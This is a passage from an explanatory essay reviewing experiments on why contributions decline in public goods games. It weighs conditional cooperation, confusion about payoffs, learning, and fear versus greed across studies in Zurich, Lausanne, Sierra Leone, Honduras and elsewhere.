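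Andreozzi and colleagues tested the first explanation by showing half the participants how their partner would have responded to every possible first move. A first mover who had transferred nothing could then discover that her partner would have kept everything even if she had been generous. If such discoveries made people give up on reciprocity, conditional cooperation should have declined faster with this information. It declined at about the same rate, which leads them to think that learning about the game mattered more. However, the other participants could also see defections and may have guessed how their partners would have responded to other moves, which weakens the evidence against disappointment.

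### Reconciling stable and changing schedules

The Trento results seem to contradict the Zurich experiment, where people filled in similar tables before and after ten rounds. Andreozzi and colleagues point out that their participants could reconsider their schedules ten times, seeing the result each time, while the Zurich participants stated theirs only once. The results may also differ because the Zurich table belonged to a new experiment, with points worth five times as much as in the ten rounds. People who had become less willing to match others may have become somewhat more willing again when the new experiment began.

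In the Zurich data, people may also have responded less to their expectations over time. Take a participant who expected others to give 8 tokens and had said she would give 4 in that case. According to the equation for rounds 1 to 5, she would give about 6.0 tokens. According to the equation for rounds 6 to 10, she would give about 5.3. That difference is roughly a fifth of the fall in average contributions between the two halves, which was about 3.2 tokens. Lower expectations seem to account for most of the rest.

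Even in earlier studies that found stable types, many individuals may have changed type. In one that Andreozzi and colleagues describe, Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok measured the same people's schedules three times over five months. The share of each type remained stable, but nearly half the people changed type at least once. Average contributions needn't fall if as many people become conditional cooperators as stop being conditional cooperators, but in Trento most of the changes were away from conditional cooperation.

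The laboratory evidence supports imperfect matching as a cause of the decline, and probably the larger one in Zurich. It doesn't show that a person's schedule from the start of a game reliably predicts what they would do at the end.

### Fading effort in Sierra Leone

Willingness to cooperate may fade over years as well as over ten rounds. In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) studied 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone who took out loans in groups, usually of five. If a group didn't repay in full, all its members lost access to future credit. Each member therefore had an incentive to pay as little as possible while the others made up the difference.

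Sabin and colleagues studied repayments by groups of borrowers over as long as five years. The share of each monthly instalment that groups paid on time tended to fall during a loan, by about 2.2 percentage points a month after adjusting for other factors. It recovered when a new loan began, but then fell faster than before. In interviews, borrowers described becoming "relaxed" and "tired of paying". The researchers attribute the pattern to fading motivation and effort, and argue against explanations based on learning, strategy or changes in people's ability to pay.

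Repaying a group loan differs from contributing in a public goods game because a borrower whose payment completes the instalment may gain more than she pays. The lender also recorded only each group's total payments. These could fall because all the members were losing motivation, or because one member paid less and the others, as conditional cooperators, then paid less too. The interviews make fading motivation plausible, but the payment records can't show how much of the decline came from each cause.

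### Villages where some groups kept contributing

If imperfect matching causes contributions to fall, groups whose members match each other closely should be able to keep cooperating. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Honduras, where 2,591 people in 134 villages played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Contributions split early into a high path and a low path, and people rarely moved between them. Cooperation was very likely to end high where about 60 percent of players gave more than average in the first few rounds.

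They estimate that a player gave about one unit more when the other members had given one unit more in the previous round. Exact matchers in the Zurich simulations behave in much the same way, and they stay at their starting level. The equations for real Zurich participants imply a much weaker response. If the others give one token more, an average participant gives only about 0.3 tokens more in the next round, and about 0.7 more if the others keep up the increase for many rounds.

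The Honduran estimate may be too high. Papamichalis and colleagues used other members' contributions in earlier rounds as one of their instruments, which is valid only if those contributions affect a player's current choice through the previous round alone. In Zurich, people kept more than half of their old belief from one round to the next, so earlier contributions still influenced them directly. If Honduran villagers form expectations in a similar way, the estimate combines the effects of several rounds. Because the groups were fixed, strategy may also have helped sustain high contributions. Even in these villages, people moved from the high path to the low one more often than the reverse.

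## Confusion and learning as rival explanations

Imperfect matching can explain the fall in contributions only if people know that giving costs them money. Several researchers doubt that most participants know this. They think many players are trying to earn as much as they can but misjudge how, and put tokens in the project as if they were investing money. On this view, players give less over the rounds because they learn that they earn more by keeping their tokens.

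Suppose a third player, Vera, cares only about her own money but mistakenly believes that she earns the most by giving exactly what the others give. Her contribution table would be identical to Miles's. If she understood the payoffs, she would enter zero in every row, while Miles would keep matching the others. Vera also makes a zero contribution harder to interpret. If she gives nothing because she expects the others to give nothing, she is both selfish and acting on a low expectation.

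### Kindness or confusion

After the ten rounds of his 1988 experiment with Partners and Strangers, Andreoni announced that participants would play again. Contributions rose, especially among the Partners. Economists call this the restart effect. If contributions had fallen only because people learned that giving loses money, restarting should not have raised them, since people would not forget that lesson in a few minutes.

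In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments: Kindness or Confusion?* (1995), Andreoni tried to measure how much giving comes from misunderstanding. He paid some participants by how their earnings ranked against other players' earnings, rather than by the earnings themselves. Each token a player gave put her one token further behind every other member of her group, so giving could only harm her rank. The total prize money was fixed, so the group as a whole couldn't gain either. Andreoni therefore counted these participants' contributions as confusion. Other participants saw their ranks but received their ordinary earnings, and he counted whatever they gave beyond what the participants paid by rank gave as kindness. On average about 75 percent of participants cooperated, and he estimated that about half of them did so out of confusion and half out of kindness.

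Someone who gave in the ranked version because she wanted another player to win would be counted as confused. Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, note that the design tends to overstate confusion. They instead replaced the other group members with computers and made sure the human player knew.

### Giving to computers

A token given to a group of computers costs the player 0.6 and helps nobody. Kindness, fairness and reciprocity seem to be ruled out as motives, so it is natural to treat any giving as a mistake.

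Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people who play with computers divide into the same types as people who play with humans. According to Katuščák and Miklánek, about 50 percent were conditional cooperators, both in this experiment and in an earlier one by Paul Ferraro and Christian Vossler. Burton-Chellew and his co-authors also found that people's choices with computers were correlated with their choices with humans, which makes it less likely that the similar proportions are a coincidence. People who misunderstood how to maximise their earnings gave more. Passing the standard control questions didn't guarantee understanding, which is a problem for the Zurich experiments because they relied on such questions.

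Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, tested 616 people in Lausanne, most of them students, with the same payoffs as in Zurich. Each participant first made one decision in a group with three computers that chose at random. The instructions said that this choice would not affect anyone else's earnings. Even so, 82 percent contributed, and the average contribution was 8.2 of 20 tokens.

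Participants then played nine rounds in fixed groups of four people and afterwards repeated the decision with computers. This time they gave the computers between 27 and 35 percent of their tokens on average, depending on what information they had received during the nine rounds. Contributions to human groups had by then fallen to between 19 and 34 percent, so in at least one version people gave more to random computers than to the people they had been playing with.

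Kindness can't explain that, but a habit of matching others' contributions could, because a computer that chooses at random gives about half its tokens on average, more than the humans were giving by the end. Vera would behave this way too.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin also asked participants whether someone who wants to maximise her earnings in a single round should base her contribution on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no, and only 25 percent chose it. Another 53 percent said yes, 19 percent said sometimes and 3 percent didn't know. In the second test with computers, 77 percent of the people who didn't answer correctly had contributed something, compared with 49 percent of those who answered correctly.

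The gap supports the view that people give to computers because they misunderstand the payoffs. But about half of those who answered correctly had just given tokens to a computer. Some of them may have guessed, since there were only four possible answers. Others may have known that giving would cost them money and done it anyway, in which case the computer test overstates confusion.

When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked people what had motivated them when playing with humans, 54 percent chose making as much money as possible and 6 percent chose making more than others. The researchers treat the combined 60 percent as a minimum for the selfish share, because people don't like to admit to selfishness. The other 40 percent chose avoiding unequal outcomes or helping the group. Participants answered after nine rounds of mostly falling contributions, so their answers may not describe how they felt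 at the start.

### Why some games are easier to learn

A player who learns from her own earnings can find it hard to notice that giving loses money, because her earnings also depend on what the others give. Suppose she gives 10 tokens in one round while the other three give 18 in total. She earns 10 + 0.4 × 28 = 21.2. In the next round she gives only 5, but the others give 3 in total, so she earns 15 + 0.4 × 8 = 18.2. Her earnings fell even though giving less saved her 3 tokens.

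Burton-Chellew and West measure how easily this happens by calculating what share of a player's possible range of payoffs depends on her own choice. They call this share her influence. With a marginal per capita return of a (below 1) and n players,

influence = (1 − a) / [(1 − a) + a(n − 1)].

In the Zurich game, a player can change her own payoff by up to 12 tokens and the other three can change it by up to 24, so she has one third of the total influence over it. Her share is smaller in larger groups and when contributions earn a higher return.

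| Group size | Return | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2% |

If people learn from their payoffs, contributions should fall fastest where influence is high. To test whether people can learn this way, Burton-Chellew and West had 216 people in Oxford put virtual coins into a "black box" for 16 rounds. The box returned an amount that depended partly on other players' coins, but participants didn't know that other players were involved and could improve only by trial and error. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent. Where influence was 11 or 12 percent, contributions ended at just over half, so on average people had learned nothing. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports that contributions fell about as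 fast when the hidden partners were computers.

Burton-Chellew and West found the same pattern in 237 published games with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at 49 percent on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. The decline was faster in games where players had more influence. This fits the exceptions Ledyard listed, such as the very slow decline at a return of 0.75 and the lack of any decline in groups of 40 and 100. Influence mattered less when players could see their group-mates' earnings, presumably because they could also learn from others' results.

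Burton-Chellew and West compared this explanation with several based on fairness or generosity, and none predicted the rate of decline nearly as well. However, they assumed that the proportions of cooperative and uncooperative types don't depend on the return or the group size, arguing that the idea of stable types would otherwise mean little. Fehr and Schmidt don't assume this. In their model, a free-rider is less likely to end everyone else's contributions when the return is high, so inequality aversion also predicts a slower decline at high returns.

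The effect of group size is harder to explain with Fehr and Schmidt's model. If 30 percent of people are free-riders and the return is 0.4, their condition rules out contributions in about 66 percent of groups of three and 75 percent of groups of 12. Contributions should therefore fade slightly sooner in large groups, but they last longer, which learning explains better.

Burton-Chellew and West also examined ten games in which the return was above 1, so giving everything was best for each player and for the group. The 255 participants at first gave only 66 percent. Burton-Chellew and West attribute the shortfall to confusion or spite, but a dislike of earning less than others could also explain it. At a return of 1.2, a player who gives a token while the others keep theirs gains 0.2 but falls one token behind each of them. If her α, the weight she puts on being behind, is above 0.2, she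 would rather keep the token. She would give it if she expected the others to give theirs, so even here a low contribution may come from a low expectation.

Some evidence also suggests that learning is not a complete explanation. In *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) compared a standard game with one in which players had only limited information. They concluded that simple learning can't generate the decline that economists usually attribute to conditional cooperators. Learning can sometimes produce a steep decline, as it did in the Oxford black box, but players in an ordinary game have much more information than players in a black box.

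### Hiding either the payoffs or the other players

After an ordinary round, players usually learn how much the others gave and how much they themselves earned, so a fall in contributions could be a response to either. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated these two kinds of information during the nine rounds with humans.

| What players saw after each round | Groups | Fall in contributions per round | Groups with a significant downward trend |
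| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 21 | about 1.0 points | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 points | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 points | 70% |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 points | 65% |

Contributions fell significantly faster when players saw their own earnings than when they saw what others had given. The faster decline alone doesn't prove that players learned from their payoffs, because a player who sees her earnings can work out what the others gave. If she gave 8 tokens and earned 20, the project must have held 20 tokens, so the other three gave 12 in total.

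The comparison between the second and last rows avoids this problem. Players who already know the others' contributions learn nothing from seeing their own earnings, provided they understand the payoffs. Yet showing them their earnings made their contributions fall by an extra 1.5 points per round. This is good evidence that many players hadn't been working out their payoffs. It is slightly weaker evidence that they were confused, because being reminded of their earnings could also turn their attention from the group to themselves.

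Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of seeing others' contributions negligible, which goes further than their data allow. Contributions fell about 0.9 points per round faster with this information than without any, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.45 points slower to 2.17 points faster. The point estimate is about a quarter of the decline when people saw everything, and the upper end of the interval exceeds the estimated effect of adding payoff information.

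Lausanne participants who saw no information during the nine rounds gave 9 percentage points less to the computers afterwards than before, whereas Neugebauer and colleagues found no decline without information. Changed expectations of other people can't explain this drop, because the computers chose at random both times. Participants could reread the instructions at any time, and at least some seem to have worked out the payoffs just by thinking about them for longer.

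### The restart effect reconsidered

Payoff-based learning can't explain the restart effect on its own, so its defenders need an additional explanation. In *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, Burton-Chellew (2022) reproduced the effect, then changed the conditions. The effect disappeared when group members couldn't see contributions and so couldn't influence what others did. It still occurred when participants knew they were playing with computers that copied human decisions. Burton-Chellew concludes that selfish strategy and irrational beliefs about the payoffs, not altruism, cause the effect.

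People who give more to computers after a restart can't be trying to help the computers, so that result does suggest some kind of error. The result for invisible contributions is more ambiguous. After a restart, a player might also give in the hope that others will see it and follow. If nobody can see contributions, players can't set an example and have less reason to expect others to try, so both conditional cooperators and selfish players have less reason to start giving again. The experiment makes it unlikely that people give more after a restart simply because they enjoy giving, but that wasn't the main alternative to confusion.

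A kind of restart effect also occurred among the Sierra Leonean borrowers Sabin and colleagues studied. When a group went on to another loan, the share of the instalment paid on time rose by an average of 4.24 percentage points. Staff reminded borrowers of their joint responsibility before each new loan, and a reminder seems more likely to revive people's motivation than to make them forget how to save money. But these borrowers can gain by paying, so their behavior is weak evidence about whether students misunderstand a game in which giving always loses them money.

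### Telling people which strategy pays

If most conditional cooperators are like Vera, explaining the game to them should turn them into free-riders. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tested this with 93 students in Munich, who played in groups of three with a return of 0.5. About half read standard instructions. The others read an extra paragraph explaining that a player earns the most by giving nothing, whatever the others do, and that the group earns the most if everyone gives everything. All the students then filled in a contribution table and played ten rounds.

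| | Standard instructions | Best strategies explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 48 | 45 |
| Free-riders | 12.5% | 17.8% |
| Conditional cooperators | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Average slope of schedules | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Unconditional contribution | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Average contribution over ten rounds | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| Control questions answered correctly | 75% | 81% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show much about average contributions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on unconditional contributions runs from a fall of about 3.9 tokens to a rise of about 1.5, so the researchers can't rule out that the explanation reduced giving by 40 percent.

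If half of the conditional cooperators had been like Vera and had understood the explanation, their share should have dropped from about 60 to 30 percent. Instead, it was 67 percent, with a confidence interval from roughly 53 to 80 percent. This is the strongest evidence that people who match others' contributions are not simply mistaken about what earns them the most money.

This depends on whether people understood the explanation. Their scores on the control questions were not significantly better than the other group's, and they still got about a fifth of the answers wrong. The extra paragraph also warned them that anyone who gives more than the others will earn less than them, which may have encouraged some people to match others instead of giving a fixed amount or nothing.

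### The 2024 dispute over comprehension

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained people thoroughly before comparing games with humans and games with computers. Participants had to answer ten control questions correctly before they could continue. The mix of player types differed significantly between the human and computer games, and people gave significantly more when they played with humans. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences play a crucial role in contributions to human groups.

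The difference between the versions shows that some people care who receives their tokens, but not that confusion is rare, because people like Vera give to humans and computers alike. Wang and colleagues based that claim on a question about how to maximise earnings, which only 2.5 percent of participants got wrong in their first experiment and 4 percent in their second.

Two letters in the same journal disputed this. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that participants in the second experiment also answered the question that Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used in 2016. It looks very similar to the other question, but 74 percent of participants got it wrong.

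Wang and colleagues described a one-shot game in which the other members contribute 30 units in total, and asked "if you want to maximize your own benefit, how much should you contribute". The 2016 question was whether the amount a player should contribute to maximise her earnings in a round would "depend on what the other people in their group contribute". Someone who fully understands the game should give the correct answers, which are zero to the first question and no to the second.

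A participant can answer the question about 30 units with simple arithmetic that she has just practised in training. To answer the 2016 question, she has to see that the same result holds whatever the others give. Strømland and colleagues suggest a further reason for the gap. Some people may believe their own choice can influence the others within the same round, as it could if they moved first. Wang and colleagues' question fixes what the others contribute, so it can't detect this belief.

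This belief might well lead a selfish person to give in an ordinary round, but it shouldn't affect her contribution table, where each row fixes what the others have given. Vera would fill in a rising table because she believes that matching the others' contributions earns her more, and anyone who believes that should fail the question about 30 units. If three others give 30 in total, she would answer 10, their average. The 74 percent therefore probably overstates how many people's tables reflect confusion about the payoffs. It may also include people who misread the question, since a player's earnings do depend on what others give even though her best choice does not.

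The 2.5 and 4 percent are probably too low, at least for experiments without such thorough training. Strømland and colleagues cite a study of 2,042 people by Toke Fosgaard, Lars Hansen and Erik Wengström (2017), in which about 40 percent answered a similar question wrongly, although they had also passed a quiz beforehand. Confused and unconfused people in that study differed substantially in their types. Wang and colleagues found no significant relationship between confusion and type, but they had only 72 participants. About 53 answered wrongly and 19 correctly, so they would usually have missed any difference in the share of conditional cooperators smaller than about 37 percentage points.

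Asking people whether they understood is even less reliable, because someone like Vera, who thinks she understands the game, would say yes. Only 2.8 percent of participants told Struwe and colleagues that they hadn't fully understood the task, and excluding them didn't change the results.

In the other letter, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object that Wang and colleagues can't show that extra training reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with ordinary training. Fosgaard and Wengström also note that people in the computer version still gave substantial amounts. In an earlier study with Hansen, they paid people to answer six questions about what is best for the player and what is best for the group. People made mistakes about both, and the number of mistakes depended on whether the instructions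 described the choice as giving to the project or taking from it.

A player who would like to help the group may still keep her tokens because she doesn't realise that contributing them raises the group's total earnings. An experimenter who saw only her all-zero contribution table would probably call her a free-rider, although she is neither selfish nor pessimistic about the others.

Wang and colleagues answered both letters and stated their position in the titles of their replies. *Reply to Strømland et al.* (2024) argues that researchers should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation, and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (2024) repeats that confusion should not be used as an explanation. This is sensible advice for future experiments, but it doesn't settle how many participants were confused in the experiments economists have already run, most of which used less training.

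### Whether people match computers out of habit

Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms may be the main reason people give to computers. In everyday life, people who share a task or a bill often try to contribute about as much as everyone else, and they may apply the same rule in a laboratory without asking who benefits. Such a person knows that giving costs her money, so she isn't confused about the payoffs, but she isn't giving out of kindness either.

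People may also treat a computer somewhat like a person. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* reports that participants in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated with a computer about as often as with a human, but defected 16 percent more against a roulette wheel. However, they were not told how the computer worked. Participants in Lausanne knew that their computers chose at random, much as a roulette wheel does, and 82 percent still gave something.

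Ferraro and Vossler, cited by Fosgaard and Wengström, found that people gave less to computers when the instructions called contributions donations instead of investments. This helps a little in choosing between norms and confusion as explanations. Someone who gives because she thinks it will make money would be more likely to give when contributions are called investments. A person who follows a norm of doing her share has no obvious reason to give less when they are called donations, unless the word makes her notice that nobody is there to receive one.

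Habit and confusion probably both contribute, and so does the tendency, found by Katuščák and Miklánek, to respond to irrelevant numbers. The computer test can't separate these causes. It subtracts everything people give when no human benefits, so it provides a reasonable lower estimate of how much they care about their group-mates, but what it subtracts isn't all misunderstanding. To measure how much is, an experimenter would have to explain the payoffs successfully and then see who still gives to the computers. Vera would stop, but someone who matches out of habit might continue, and that person would behave much as Miles does in a group of humans.

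## Telling a selfish free-rider from a pessimistic one

Nora and Miles both give nothing when they expect nothing from the others. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change what they expect, or remove one of their reasons for keeping their tokens, and see who starts to give. In the contribution table, people state in advance how much they would give for each amount the others might give. Other experiments let people watch someone else give first, refund wasted contributions, or put people in groups with proven contributors.

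### What each would do if the others gave

The table below shows what Nora and Miles would contribute in several situations. It also includes Vera, who cares only about her own money but wrongly believes that matching the others earns her the most.

| Situation | Nora | Miles | Vera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-shot game, expects the others to give nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-shot game, learns that the others will give 20 each | 0 | 20 | 20 |
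| One-shot game, moves last after the others have given 20 each | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed group of known contributors, early rounds | May give, so that the others keep giving | 20 | 20 |
| The same group in the last round, if the others still give 20 each | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If someone who gave nothing starts giving once she knows that the others have given, her earlier choice to give nothing depended on what she expected of them. That doesn't prove she is unselfish, because Vera would do the same. In a fixed group, the last round provides the clearest evidence, since Nora also has a reason to give in earlier rounds.

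Someone who hears good news and still gives nothing is harder to interpret. She may be selfish, or she may not believe the news. Letting her move later removes that doubt only if everyone else has already moved. Suppose one member of a group of four gives 20 tokens and the other three, including Miles, then decide at the same time. If Miles still expects nothing from the other two, he expects an average of 6.7 tokens from the other three members, so he gives about 7.

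Gächter describes an experiment of this kind that he ran with Elke Renner. In each of ten rounds, one member of a fixed group of four contributed first, and the other three, the followers, saw the amount before deciding. In the first round, the more the leader gave, the more the followers expected from each other, and they gave about as much as they expected the others to give. In later rounds, their expectations depended more on what the other followers had given in the previous round than on the leader's latest contribution. A leader who started with a small contribution therefore found it hard to raise contributions later.

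In another experiment that Gächter describes, 126 people each belonged to two groups of three at once, with different partners in each, for 20 rounds. Most people gave more to whichever group had given more in the previous round. This held in all 14 independent sets of groups. If a person gives nothing to one group and 10 tokens to the other, a fixed habit of giving nothing can't explain her choice. But both groups stayed together throughout, so a selfish player could also have invested where her partners seemed likely to respond.

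### Fear and greed

Psychologists have tried to separate two motives for keeping money, which they call greed and fear. Greed is the wish to profit from what others give, and fear is the worry about giving in vain. In the linear game described earlier, the same amount of money is at stake under either motive, because a player who gives 20 tokens loses 12 tokens whatever the others do.

Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, used a different game, in which the project pays out only if enough people contribute. Each of seven people had $5 and could give all of it or none. If at least three people gave (five in another version), everyone received $10, including those who had kept their money.

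They compared this standard game with two variations. In one, a money-back guarantee returned the contributors' $5 if the project failed, which removed the reason for fear. In the other, anyone who had kept her $5 had to pay it if the project succeeded, which removed the reason for greed. The table shows the share of people who gave in each game and how much a player gains by giving instead of keeping, depending on what the other six do.

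| Version | Too few others give | Exactly one more is needed | Enough others give | Gave, threshold 3 | Gave, threshold 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | −$5 | +$5 | −$5 | 51% | 64% |
| Money-back guarantee | $0 | +$5 | −$5 | 61% | 65% |
| Enforced contribution | −$5 | +$5 | $0 | 86% | 93% |

Enforcement raised contributions significantly, by 35 and 29 percentage points. The guarantee raised them by 10 points and 1 point, neither a significant increase. This may not mean that people who keep their money are mostly greedy and seldom afraid.

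That doesn't follow, because even a selfish player in this game should consider what she expects the others to do. Suppose three contributors are needed, and she thinks each of the other six has a 50 percent chance of giving. Her contribution then has a 23 percent chance of deciding the outcome. There is an 11 percent chance that too few others give even with her contribution, and a 66 percent chance that enough give without it. By giving, she can expect to lose about $2.11 with the guarantee but gain about $0.63 with enforcement.

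If she thinks each of the others has only a 10 percent chance of giving, her best choices reverse. She can expect to gain about $0.41 by giving under the guarantee and to lose about $3.94 by giving under enforcement. The guarantee therefore gets selfish pessimists to give, while enforcement gets selfish optimists to give. In the standard game, at least half of the participants gave, so a selfish player with accurate expectations would have been an optimist. The results could show that participants had fairly high expectations, whatever their preferences.

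Dawes and colleagues had predicted that the guarantee would do worse, for a similar reason. If people think it will persuade others to give, they have more reason to keep their own money and profit from the others' contributions. Enforcement doesn't create this incentive, since a player who expects the others to give loses nothing by giving too. Participants' stated expectations offered some support for this explanation, although Dawes and colleagues thought that motives must also play a part.

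Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989), in *Provision of step-level public goods*, made the same comparison with 12 groups of five and a threshold of three. Each group played all three versions of the game over repeated trials. Both fear and greed kept people from contributing, but greed was the stronger motive. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989) found that a guarantee increased contributions. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, point out that Dawes and colleagues also found an increase, though it wasn't statistically significant. So a guarantee probably increases contributions somewhat in the laboratory.

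List and Lucking-Reiley also tested a refund guarantee in a real fundraising campaign. They wrote to 3,000 households in Florida asking for donations toward computers for a university research centre, and promised half of them a refund if the campaign fell short. The guarantee raised total donations by 21 percent, from $2,492 to $3,017, but about as many households gave with it (91 of 1,500) as without it (92 of 1,500). It seems to have made donors more generous without persuading more households to give. However, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in participation extends about 1.7 percentage points either way, which is wide given that only about 6 percent of households gave.

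Low expectations can give a selfish person a reason to contribute. In a volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits as long as one person pays a cost, so someone who expects nobody else to pay may do better by volunteering. *The Effects of Greed and Fear in Symmetric and Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemmas* reports that raising the payoff from letting the other player volunteer reduced volunteering more than raising the payoff when nobody does. This again suggests that greed matters more than fear, but in a game where pessimism encourages people to contribute.

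Rapoport (1985), in *Provision of Public Goods and the MCS Experimental Paradigm*, worked out which choices maximise expected earnings in threshold games under three assumptions about what players expect. The linear game requires no such calculation, because giving nothing always earns the most. But in a threshold game, a perfectly selfish player who fully understands the game may keep her money because she is pessimistic. The fear that these experiments measure therefore differs from Miles's unwillingness to give when others don't.

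### Sorting people by what they gave

A more direct test in the linear game is to put people with proven contributors and tell them so. *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People* (Gächter and Thöni, 2005) reports such a test with first-semester students in St. Gallen. The students first played a one-shot game in groups of three, with 20 tokens each and a marginal per capita return of 0.6. They didn't know what would come next, so nobody had a reason to contribute just to get into a better group.

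Gächter and Thöni then ranked 54 students by their contributions. The three who had given most formed one group, the next three another, and so on. The students learned how the experimenters had formed the groups and what their new partners had given, then played ten rounds in these groups. For comparison, 51 other students played ten rounds in random groups. Gächter and Thöni divided the sorted groups into thirds by their members' one-shot contributions, and the random groups into thirds by what they gave over the ten rounds.

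| | One-shot contribution of the sorted students | Average over ten rounds, sorted groups | Average over ten rounds, random groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top third | 18.1 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle third | 10.1 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| All groups | – | 13.9 | 9.5 |

The difference between the top thirds is weaker evidence than it seems. If some people always gave 18 tokens whatever others did, sorting could put three of them in the same group, while few random groups would contain three such people. The overall averages are more informative. If nobody cared what their partners did, sorting would only rearrange people among groups and leave the average the same. The average rose from 9.5 to 13.9 tokens, so people must have responded to their partners.

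Some of that response could have been strategic, since the groups stayed together. But in the last round, when there was no strategic reason to contribute, the median contribution in the top groups was still 20, so at least ten of the 18 people in those groups must have given everything. In random groups, last-round contributions were low and didn't differ significantly between the thirds. Evidently, at least some of the people who would have stopped giving in a random group kept giving when they had reason to trust their partners.

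The middle groups began the ten rounds contributing about as much as the middle third of random groups, but then increased their contributions. Gächter and Thöni suggest that these students were willing to cooperate but held back for fear of free-riders until they saw that their groups had none. If so, a one-shot contribution of 10 tokens partly reflected caution, and perhaps some contributions of zero did too.

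Gächter and Thöni tested this with the low groups, whose 18 members had given an average of 0.8 tokens in the one-shot game and were expected to give very little. These members gave somewhat more than the least cooperative third of random groups, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.109), and they gave nothing in the last round.

Gächter and Thöni offer two explanations. Selfish players may have realised that nobody in the group would give unless they did. Or they may have suspected that some partners had given nothing out of pessimism and would give if someone else started. In that case, a selfish player can profit by giving for nine rounds to encourage a partner like Miles.

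Nobody in the low groups kept giving in round ten, even after seeing their partners contribute. If those groups had contained many people like Miles, we might expect some of them to have done so. This suggests that most of the 18 really were selfish, but it isn't conclusive. Everyone knew that their partners had given next to nothing when there were no future rounds to consider. Miles could reasonably have expected them to give nothing in the last round too, and he would then have given nothing himself.

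Gächter and Thöni also argue that their results are hard to reconcile with contributions being errors, because errors shouldn't depend on who is in the group. That is a good argument against random mistakes, but not against Vera's mistake, which leads her to match whatever her partners give. All the students answered eight control questions correctly, but such questions don't always reveal this kind of misunderstanding.

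Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe (2007), in *Disposition, history and contributions in public goods experiments*, compared random groups with groups sorted by contributions. Participants didn't know about the sorting, so they could learn about their partners only from what happened in the game. People's first contributions were a useful guide to how cooperative they were. Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues attributed the decline in contributions in random groups to cooperative people who gave less after repeatedly meeting free-riders. If that is right, many of the zero contributions in late rounds come from people who gave at first.

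Even so, these people may have been giving for selfish reasons. An earlier version of the study, *Disposition, History and Contributions in Public Goods Experiments* (Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and colleagues, 2004), modelled contributions as "self-interested reciprocity", in which people decide how much to invest by tracking others' reputations. Such players would also stop giving when they met free-riders.

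Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2018), in *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas*, surveyed 62 papers on how groups form and found the same sensitivity to free-riders as in these two experiments, whether people chose their own groups or experimenters assigned them. When people choose, however, generous groups can attract people who simply give more. In *Sustaining cooperation through self-sorting*, participants could join groups that had committed to giving to charity. Those who preferred these groups had higher contribution schedules on average, but not steeper ones, meaning that they gave more at every level of others' contributions but were no more responsive to them.

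### Why punishment doesn't settle the question

Contributions usually rise sharply when players can pay to reduce each other's earnings, as in the experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss. People who give only under this rule could be pessimists who now expect others to give, or selfish players who want to avoid being punished for keeping their tokens.

In another part of their experiment, Gächter and Thöni allowed members to punish each other after each round. A punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. At a return of 0.6, a player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 8, but three punishment points would cost her 9. If Nora expected three points in total from her partners, even she would give everything. Miles would give more too, because he would expect the threat of punishment to make others contribute. Both explanations therefore predict the same increase in contributions.

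In random groups, the average contribution was 16.4 tokens with punishment and 9.5 without. The top sorted groups hardly used punishment and gave about the same with or without it. The low groups punished the most, mainly free-riders, yet gave only 8.8 tokens on average. Selfish people can have a reason to punish as well as to contribute, since punishing may persuade their partners to contribute in later rounds. A better test would be to let people punish each other for a while, then remove the option without warning and see who still contributes in a single final round. Even this would be imperfect, since people might expect less of others once the threat was gone.

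### Convenient pessimism

So far, we have assumed that Miles gives nothing because he expects little of others. Another person might want to keep her tokens, and come to expect little of others because this lets her keep them with a clear conscience. Her belief and her choice would look the same as Miles's.

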